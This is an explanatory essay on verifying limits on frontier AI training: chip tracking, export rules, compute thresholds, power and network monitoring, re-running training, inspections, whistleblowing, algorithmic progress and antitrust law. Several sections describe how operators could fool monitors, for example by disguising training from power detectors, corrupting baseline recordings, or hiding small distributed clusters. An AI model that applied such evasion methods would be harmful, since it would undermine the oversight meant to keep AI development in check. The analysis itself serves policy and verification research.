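Foster's account alone isn't strong evidence, because he wants the bill to pass. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. These plans make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate.

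A program that the customer installs on its servers collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, cryptographic checks can also confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to assess the chips' location.

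Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, which also includes other companies' chips. TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained how the audits will verify location. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A smuggler is unlikely to install the software voluntarily, so the software will be most useful if Nvidia keeps a complete list of chips that should be reporting and investigates any that aren't.

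Critics of the Chip Security Act also worry about cybersecurity. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips run. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that it explicitly forbids backdoors. That helps, but software can still have unintended flaws. A simple signed reply should be easier to secure than a program that collects many kinds of data from a server.

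Foreign customers may be suspicious however secure the system is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says Nvidia's underlying worry is that it could lose customers' trust and therefore market share. A stricter bill that Foster intends to introduce in 2027 could add to the suspicion. Under it, each advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and its licence would be checked before it could connect.

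### The November rule

Tracking chips does little to stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against such rentals in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

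Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. They don't need one if the final user or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then report each month which chips they sent, how many and where.

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than a set limit of computing power. The Vanguard USA puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue doing so.

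The record-keeping requirements may be the most useful part for people who want records of chips. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The government may need a firmer legal basis for these requirements. A Reuters guide in The Standard describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate remote access. Nvidia says it supports such legislation.

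### Would these measures help to slow AI?

The US government designed all of these measures to deny computing power to China and other adversaries. Slowing frontier AI would also require monitoring American companies, but the Chip Security Act covers only chips that go to a foreign country or move within one. A company that secretly broke a pause at a data centre in Texas wouldn't violate the Act, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

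The measures would also miss AI chips that China makes for itself. An agreement with China would need records that both governments could check, and China could not easily rely on records held by Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

Confirming a pause would also require more precise locations. Knowing that a chip is somewhere in Malaysia may be enough for export control, but an inspector would need to know which building it is in. A trusted server inside the data centre could help. If a chip replied to the server within 0.1 milliseconds, it would have to be within 15 km, although signing the message might alone take longer than 0.1 milliseconds. Checking what the chip was doing would require other methods, which industry groups are already wary of. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* objects that even mentioning "workload verification methods" in the bill would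 worsen foreign customers' fears about privacy.

Still, much of the work done to enforce export rules would also help to verify a slowdown. Chips that can prove their identity help inspectors both to catch smugglers and to confirm a pause, and so does experience in auditing data centres. If enforcing the export rules exposes flaws in the tracking software, engineers can fix them before a slowdown depends on it.

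The biggest gap in chip tracking may also be the easiest to fill. The United States could require American companies that own more than some minimum number of AI chips to report how many they have and where, much as exporters must now report certain shipments to Southeast Asia. Epoch has traced 78% of the world's chips to their owners without any power to make companies answer, so the government would know whom to ask first. The register would rely on companies to report honestly, with random inspections to catch any that don't.

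## Can outsiders check what the chips are used for?

A register can show that a company keeps 100,000 chips in Texas, but not whether the company is using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Nobody could enforce a pause on training without a way to tell the difference.

For today's language models, researchers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

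Parameters are another name for a model's weights. For every token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

If each of 100,000 chips delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the run takes 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days. With 10,000 chips it would take nine months.

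### Why regulators liked compute thresholds

A compute threshold triggers a rule when training a model takes more than a set number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives several reasons for using one. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict access to the chips, and regulators can count operations. Developers can also calculate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

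People who want such a limit disagree about where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements that would ban training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 28-day run described above would be illegal under two of them and would need a licence under the other two.

A threshold is based on the compute used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For the model above, that is less than 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under even the strictest of the four limits. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability with little compute, or let a finished model reason for longer. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

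Regulators have also had to rely on developers' own figures for how much compute they used. Ansari looked at the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check those figures.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations. Companies would confidentially report which large clusters they own and what they run on them. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

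- The declared work really happened as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did nothing else on the side.
- There are no hidden clusters.

A cheater will target the weakest check. If three of the checks each catch 90% of violations and the fourth catches 20%, the chance of catching a careful cheater is about 20%.

Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for months. This spares small users and allows for some measurement error. The tolerable error depends on the limit. The 100,000 chips in the example can deliver about 10^26 operations in a month. If a verifier can account for their work only to within 5%, about 5 × 10^24 operations could go unexplained. That is only 0.5% of a limit of 10^27, but five times a limit of 10^24.

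### Records and signed reports

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, because they need this for billing. Regulators could use these records now. They show who is renting computing power and how much, but not the customer's model or data. Software can also use the records to guess what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though only where users had no reason to disguise it. The records are much weaker evidence when an AI company runs its own data centre, because the company being inspected then produces them itself.

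The chips themselves could produce signed reports of what they run. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and signs a statement of which program ran. A verifier could use it to test a company's model without seeing the weights or showing the company the test questions. Only the result would leave the sealed part of the chip. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations this way with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

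A pilot like this is useful for checking what a declared model can do, but it doesn't show that anyone can monitor a whole cluster. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the GPU versions did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, and a frontier run needs thousands of them. Baker and colleagues also expect existing versions to be hackable. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 alone in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Protection that keeps out ordinary criminals may be enough for a cloud customer, but a treaty would need protection against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

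### Chips that count or limit their own work

A chip could also count its own operations, and slow down or stop when it had used up its allowance. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence when someone is trying to cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging. One proposed design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

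The extra circuitry would be cheap, but building and distributing it would be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Replacing existing chips would be faster, but Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

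A meter only needs to reveal a total, so it would protect trade secrets well. A chip that needs permission to keep working again raises the worry about government control. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or having each country license its own chips while the verifier sees every licence but can't refuse any. Under the second arrangement, outsiders would learn about undeclared use but couldn't switch off the chips.

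Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, including meters and tamper-resistant limits, are among the least developed. Governments could require better records soon, but secure chips still have to be developed.

### Measuring power from outside

Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems, because a verifier can build and guard them separately and add them to existing data centres. They could measure power, which training and inference draw in different patterns. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at high power, drop to lower power while they exchange results, and start again, often about once a second. Inference draws power less regularly because customers' requests begin and end at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites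 a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the rated power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea by clamping a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A detector learned from recordings of permitted work alone and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

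That is a very good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier might ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips raise alarms at the same time, as they should during a frontier run. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so the experiment can't show how well this would work. It also didn't include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector.

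The detector also needs trustworthy recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm during nearly all of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would notice the mistake. Recordings corrupted by an operator were more dangerous, because the detector could then miss training while appearing to work normally. Running known training to test the alarm would expose some of these failures, but not all.

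Earlier detectors instead learned from labelled examples of training. According to Kimpson, two of them reached 97% and 98% accuracy under normal conditions, but their detection rate fell as low as 43% for some disguised training that was not in those examples.

Putting a probe on every chip would take millions of devices. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead simulated a single meter on a whole facility's power supply, taking at least two readings a second. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways to hide training. The most effective escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs.

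In small-scale training, an operator who used the most effective way of hiding also needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get an equally good model. If the same were true of frontier models, the 28-day run would take 54 to 102 days, so even a meter that a cheat could sometimes fool would slow him down.

This evidence is weaker than the single-chip experiment because the data came from a model of a data centre. The method detects a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. Still, a power reading reveals far less than a copy of the weights, and facilities already meter their electricity. Ansari thinks power monitoring can already find large clusters but can't yet distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

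### Monitoring the network

Taps on the connections between servers would show much more. They could record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and a verifier could compare it with what the declared work should produce. The comparison might expose a false declaration or a large undeclared job.

But the sample could contain parts of a company's model or its customers' data. Baker and colleagues therefore want sealed computers to do the analysis and release only a small result, such as whether the traffic matched. Both sides would have to inspect the taps, since a country would not want a rival's device in its data centres if the device might spy on or sabotage them. Simple, published designs would make inspection easier. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key, which could make the data centre less secure.

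Network taps between servers miss data that passes between chips in the same server. Capturing all of that data would require redesigning specialised hardware that sits beside the chips, or sometimes in the same package. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the software to interpret them as unsolved research problems, so network monitoring is further from use than power meters.

### Re-running some of the work

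A company could give the verifier its training data, its code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that the results roughly matched the company's saved copies.

Repeating a sample of intervals takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Suppose a company divides the 28-day run into 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten of them, or 1%. That would take 1,000 chips about 28 days. If a tenth of the intervals were false, the verifier would have a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. Repeating 30 intervals would raise the chance to 96%.

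Re-running can confirm a declared run, but it can't reveal undeclared ones. To check for those, the verifier has to show that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did, perhaps by using power meters. The two methods complement each other, because a power meter alone can't confirm what data a company trained on.

Checking how chips are used also requires access to a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a computing cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the company or its government would control what information left the room. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a determined state. The verifier must also distinguish a real training history from a forged one, and Ansari thinks the methods for doing this still need basic development.

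### Inspectors on site

Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running declared work. Inspections can also start much sooner than re-running can. Inspectors can count machines, look for tampering and check that security cameras are working, but they can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

Inspectors might still learn things that a host wants to keep secret, such as the layout of a military data centre. Nuclear inspections deal with this partly by having the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. An embedded evaluator would see more. The AI Futures Project wants auditors with this kind of access to check that the computing power a company says is serving customers really is. This would make false records harder to maintain, but the company would have to trust the auditors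 with much of what its own staff know.

If inspectors and sensors left too much doubt, governments could still have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a reliable last resort, which is one reason they think governments could control declared chips. They also point out that a verifier can monitor each declared chip even if a dangerous model comes to need very few, although lower limits would cover more owners and raise the cost.

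### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees may know about a secret project even if the power readings look normal. They could report it to the verifier privately, and regular in-person meetings would make it harder for an employer or government to silence them. Employees might also reveal a violation by accident if they gave inconsistent answers in interviews. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could agree in advance on a narrow set of questions.

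These programmes need no new technology, and they work best against large projects. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20.

The 1% figure is invented, and colleagues who are loyal to one another or fear the same government don't decide independently whether to speak up. Team size still matters, and automating AI research could let a company run a secret project with far fewer people. Interviews and whistleblowing may therefore be most useful in the next few years, before better hardware is ready. The AI Futures Project thinks they might be enough to enforce domestic limits on how companies use their compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

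Intelligence agencies could look for the same evidence without a company's consent. But a government may not want to reveal how it learned something, which makes any accusation it makes hard for other countries to check.

### When training looks like inference

If verifiers couldn't tell training from inference, a pause on training would mean either trusting the company or shutting down its existing models too.

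Pretraining is fairly easy to recognise, but reinforcement learning is harder because part of it is inference. Companies use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its performance on long tasks. The model runs inference to produce many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

It can take up most of the chips' time. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. But a model writes one token after another, which uses the chips less efficiently. Suppose that they work at a tenth of their training speed while writing, and that the developer keeps one attempt in four. For each token that the model learns from, it has written four, so the times are in the ratio

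(4 × 2 × 10) : 6 = 80 : 6.

About 93% of the project's time goes on inference, so a power meter would record mostly inference even though the project's purpose is to train a better model. The training in Kimpson's experiment was ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector could recognise this kind of training. Ansari expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart as AI methods change.

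The same problem makes a compute limit harder to define. The MIRI draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the stages after pretraining. If only the compute used for learning counts, the 400-billion-parameter model could learn from about 42 billion tokens before reaching the limit. If the compute used to generate attempts also counts, and the developer keeps one attempt in four, the model could learn from only about 18 billion.

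To tell training from inference, verifiers could check whether a model's weights change, since training changes them and inference doesn't. Barnett mentions a related approach for dangerous models, in which monitors confirm that chips run only approved models. A verifier could take a digital fingerprint of an approved model and check that the chips serving customers still run exactly those weights. The check would have to run on something more reliable than the company's own software, such as a secure chip.

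A model whose weights aren't changing can still generate data for a later training run, possibly on other chips. The AI Futures Project wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on anything saved while serving customers. A sensor on the chip can't verify that promise, because the chip does the same calculation whether an answer goes to a customer or into a training set, so auditors would have to find out where the answer went.

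## How long do limits on computing power keep working?

Even if verifiers could account for every chip and every training run, a limit on training compute would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t.

Barnett cites estimates of g that run from about 3 to 60. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the difference is enormous.

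| Years from now | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A cluster of 100,000 of the chips from the earlier example takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. After three years at the low rate, 3,700 chips could reach the same capability in the same time, and inspectors would still be looking for a data centre. At the high rate, a single chip could reach it in about 13 days. The strictest of the four draft agreements, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, would stop blocking this capability after a little over four years at the low rate and after 13 months at the high rate.

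### Why the estimates differ so much

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used newer models and estimated how much less training compute they needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The median decline across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold.

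In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed this literature and added his own guess, which he said might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold; 10 and 20 by other methods | 2 to 50 across model families |
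| MIRI | Includes some post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Scher expects 20 for the next year, 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho | All training | About 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Some of the spread in estimates is noise, because developers often keep their training compute secret and a trend line may be based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement, which is implausible.

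Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, make all later models look efficient. Scher replied that at capability levels without those models, the compute needed still fell roughly 17- to 26-fold a year. This supports his median estimate better than the 60-fold figure in the title. Newer models may also have been trained more for the benchmarks, which would inflate every recent estimate.

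The low figure has problems too. When Ho recalculated its interval with updated data, the interval widened to 1.5- to 64-fold. The figure does have some independent support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved about every nine months, and that the cost of running language models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, fell at a similar rate. But the data on running costs cover only two benchmarks and a few open models.

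Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved. They do this partly by distillation, or training on a larger model's output. If a compute limit stops everyone from building a dangerous model, nobody has one to distil from, so the 60-fold rate is probably too high for abilities that don't exist yet. The rate is more relevant to a government that wants to keep an existing ability from spreading.

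Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the most efficient developer could build a model that the least efficient would need about 6 × 10^26 FLOP to match.

### Does better software need big computers?

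If developers need large amounts of compute to improve their methods, a compute limit would slow this decay as well as training runs. The same study gives some reason to expect this. Over the period it covers, compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold (about twelve doublings), while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient (about three doublings).

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that scale may have produced much of the measured progress. Its experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, without any new invention. In Ho's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued, it would be over 20,000 times as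 efficient at 10^23. Most of the total gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

A compute limit would stop developers from making gains of this sort. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the last figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and a compute limit might do little to stop developers from improving their data.

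Small experiments can produce some useful ideas. An earlier study by Barnett traced the innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half were developed using less than the equivalent of eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago review which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Practitioners also report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at scale.

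These findings are compatible. Someone with eight chips could keep making modest improvements and collecting promising ideas, but would struggle to tell which ideas would work in a frontier model. A strict limit would probably slow algorithmic progress substantially but not stop it.

### Training across many small sites

A developer might also evade a limit by spreading one training run over clusters too small for anyone to monitor. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Pooled computers are much harder to find than the companies' data centres, which are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, each of which would still be a huge building with a huge electricity bill.

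The main obstacle to decentralized training is bandwidth. In ordinary training, chips share their results after every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 that way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed.

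In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each site trained for 30 steps at a time and compressed its updates more than 146-fold. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. The model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre in 2023.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
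|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Largest data-centre runs | – | – | Over 10^26 |

The last row comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model, larger than Covenant-72B, in July 2025. Its announcement gives no token count, so the claim can't go in the table.

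Pluralis-8B was a small run, but it used 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. *Agora* (2026) describes how the system gives each machine only part of the model, so no participant ever has all the weights. A regulator might struggle to find anybody to hold responsible, although the developers ran a few machines of their own.

In late 2025, models trained over the internet, on computers in many places, used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. Epoch AI found that their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. A network as large as Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Splitting up the work also wastes some compute. Extrapolation from small tests suggests that a run over 10,000 sites might need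 six times as much compute for the same result.

But these projects can undermine a limit without catching up to the frontier. Training Covenant-72B already took almost half the computation allowed under the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, then within three years a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need less than Covenant-72B did.

Public projects are at least easy to watch, because they advertise for contributors. A government that hid a hundred small clusters and linked them with its own cables would be more worrying. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of any unmonitored cluster, so that a large model would be harder to fit on it, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it.

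### More thinking at run time

A training limit doesn't count the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model. Its owner could do this for a million problems with under 1% of the training compute.

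Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models improved on some mathematics and science benchmarks by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. On those tasks, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would then have allowed about the same performance as a limit of 10^26 had before. Other abilities may have improved much less.

Running many copies of a model through very long reasoning takes a lot of chips. If a model became dangerous only when it ran on thousands of chips, inspectors could look for that use in the large data centres they already monitor for training. They would have little to detect if the model became dangerous after a few hours on a few chips.

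### What builds up during a pause

Some people oppose a pause because they expect progress to jump when it ends. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and then companies would use everything at once. This is often called a hardware overhang, although ideas build up as well as hardware. If the compute available for a training run grows by a factor of h each year and methods improve by a factor of a, a pause of T years leaves room for a jump in effective compute of

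(h × a)^T.

If h = 5, the recent growth rate at the frontier, and a = 3, a two-year pause would allow a jump of (5 × 3)², or 225-fold.

After the pause, companies would go straight from a system they understood fairly well to one trained with 225 times the effective compute, with no intermediate models to learn from. They might all do it in the same month. The jump wouldn't put AI ahead of where it would have been without the pause, since the same chips and ideas would have existed anyway.

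One reply is that a pause would also slow the build-up. Companies buy many of their chips to train better models, and would presumably buy fewer during a pause. If h fell to 2 and a to 1.5, the jump would be only ninefold.

Another reply is that companies could use the freed chips to serve customers, as AI Futures Project proposes. This would make a pause much cheaper, but it partly weakens the first reply. If serving customers is profitable, companies will keep buying chips, so a pause that is easier on the industry may leave a larger stock of chips, which companies can move back to training on the day the pause ends. They might also use the pause to generate training data for later.

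Lifting the limit in steps is better. If governments let effective compute triple every six months, a 225-fold backlog would last about two and a half years, and they could stop if a model worried them. Under the AI Futures Project's milder scheme, in which companies keep 5% of their compute for advancing capabilities, a regulator could raise that share to 10% and then 20%. This would still require capability tests, because better methods would add to the effect of each increase.

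These steps work only while somebody can enforce them, so the stockpile objection is strongest if an agreement collapses. The project warns that an international deal could leave "dry tinder", meaning compute that nobody is using to improve AI. For that case it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which suggests that a country that broke the deal would lose its chips too. It thinks the problem is smaller for a pause in one country, which would probably last only about a year. The objection is therefore a good argument against a long, total pause with no plan for ending it, but a much weaker one against a slowdown that lets some training continue.

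### Lowering the limit

Governments could try to keep up with better methods by lowering the limit every year. At the low rate of 3-fold a year, this would be bearable for a while. A limit that started at 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which would still affect only organisations with thousands of chips. At 10-fold a year, it would fall to 10^23 over the same period and ban a repeat of Covenant-72B. At 60-fold a year, it would cover work that a university group could do on one chip, and inspectors would have to monitor much of computer science.

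Nobody would know how fast to lower the limit until they saw what new models could do. A government could allow the models it feared by lowering the limit too slowly, or ban harmless research by lowering it too fast.

### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that countries could use to check whether others were complying with such restrictions, but it doesn't decide which research to ban.

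He guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Suppose that effort fell to 10% and that methods then doubled in efficiency a tenth as often. After three years, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 7 × 10^25 if methods had been improving threefold a year before the ban, and 3 × 10^25 if they had been improving 60-fold. Even a ban that failed to stop all research could therefore make a compute limit last much longer. This calculation is optimistic, though, because the researchers who carried on might be the best ones, and cutting the number of researchers to a tenth usually cuts progress by less than that.

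Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could start quickly. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier, few enough to interview.

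At known AI companies, he would rely more on software. An AI system could read the company's code and report only whether it contained a forbidden method. Inspectors could also review every large training run for methods nobody had used before. A secret laboratory might discover something on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use the discovery on a large monitored cluster without exposing it. The review wouldn't catch a laboratory with enough hidden chips to do the large training run itself.

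Some of the other mechanisms Scher lists would be unpleasant to work under, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal phones, polygraphs and sting operations. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers to a government reviewer before publishing them. The United States has done something like this for nuclear weapons, where design information is secret by default, but AI research has far more civilian uses. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by writing bad rules.

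The rules would be hard to write well. A method that makes training cheaper would help both someone building a dangerous model and a hospital training a model to read scans. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, so a broad ban would stop some of the safety work that a pause is meant to allow time for. The project proposes making all AI research public during an international slowdown, which would make the research easier to check and give companies less reason to pursue an advantage. But publishing everything would conflict with another of Scher's aims, to keep efficient methods away from people with untracked chips.

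Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that AI systems capable of research would make it worse because a secret project would no longer need rare human experts. Governments could monitor AI systems with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would raise, but only if the systems ran on chips the governments knew about.

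## May competing laboratories legally agree to slow down?

The leading companies could agree to limit training or hold back some research without a government order. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and good intentions are a weaker defence than most people expect.

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues under section 1 must prove that two or more independent companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade, so a company that decides by itself to produce less doesn't violate it.

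### How courts judge an agreement

A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, or in themselves, including agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals made such an agreement, the judge won't consider whether it was harmless or well meant. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that these agreements are very likely to harm competition. A flat ban saves courts from examining each one, though it will sometimes condemn an agreement that did no harm.

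Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or delaying better products. The companies can then show that it also helped competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

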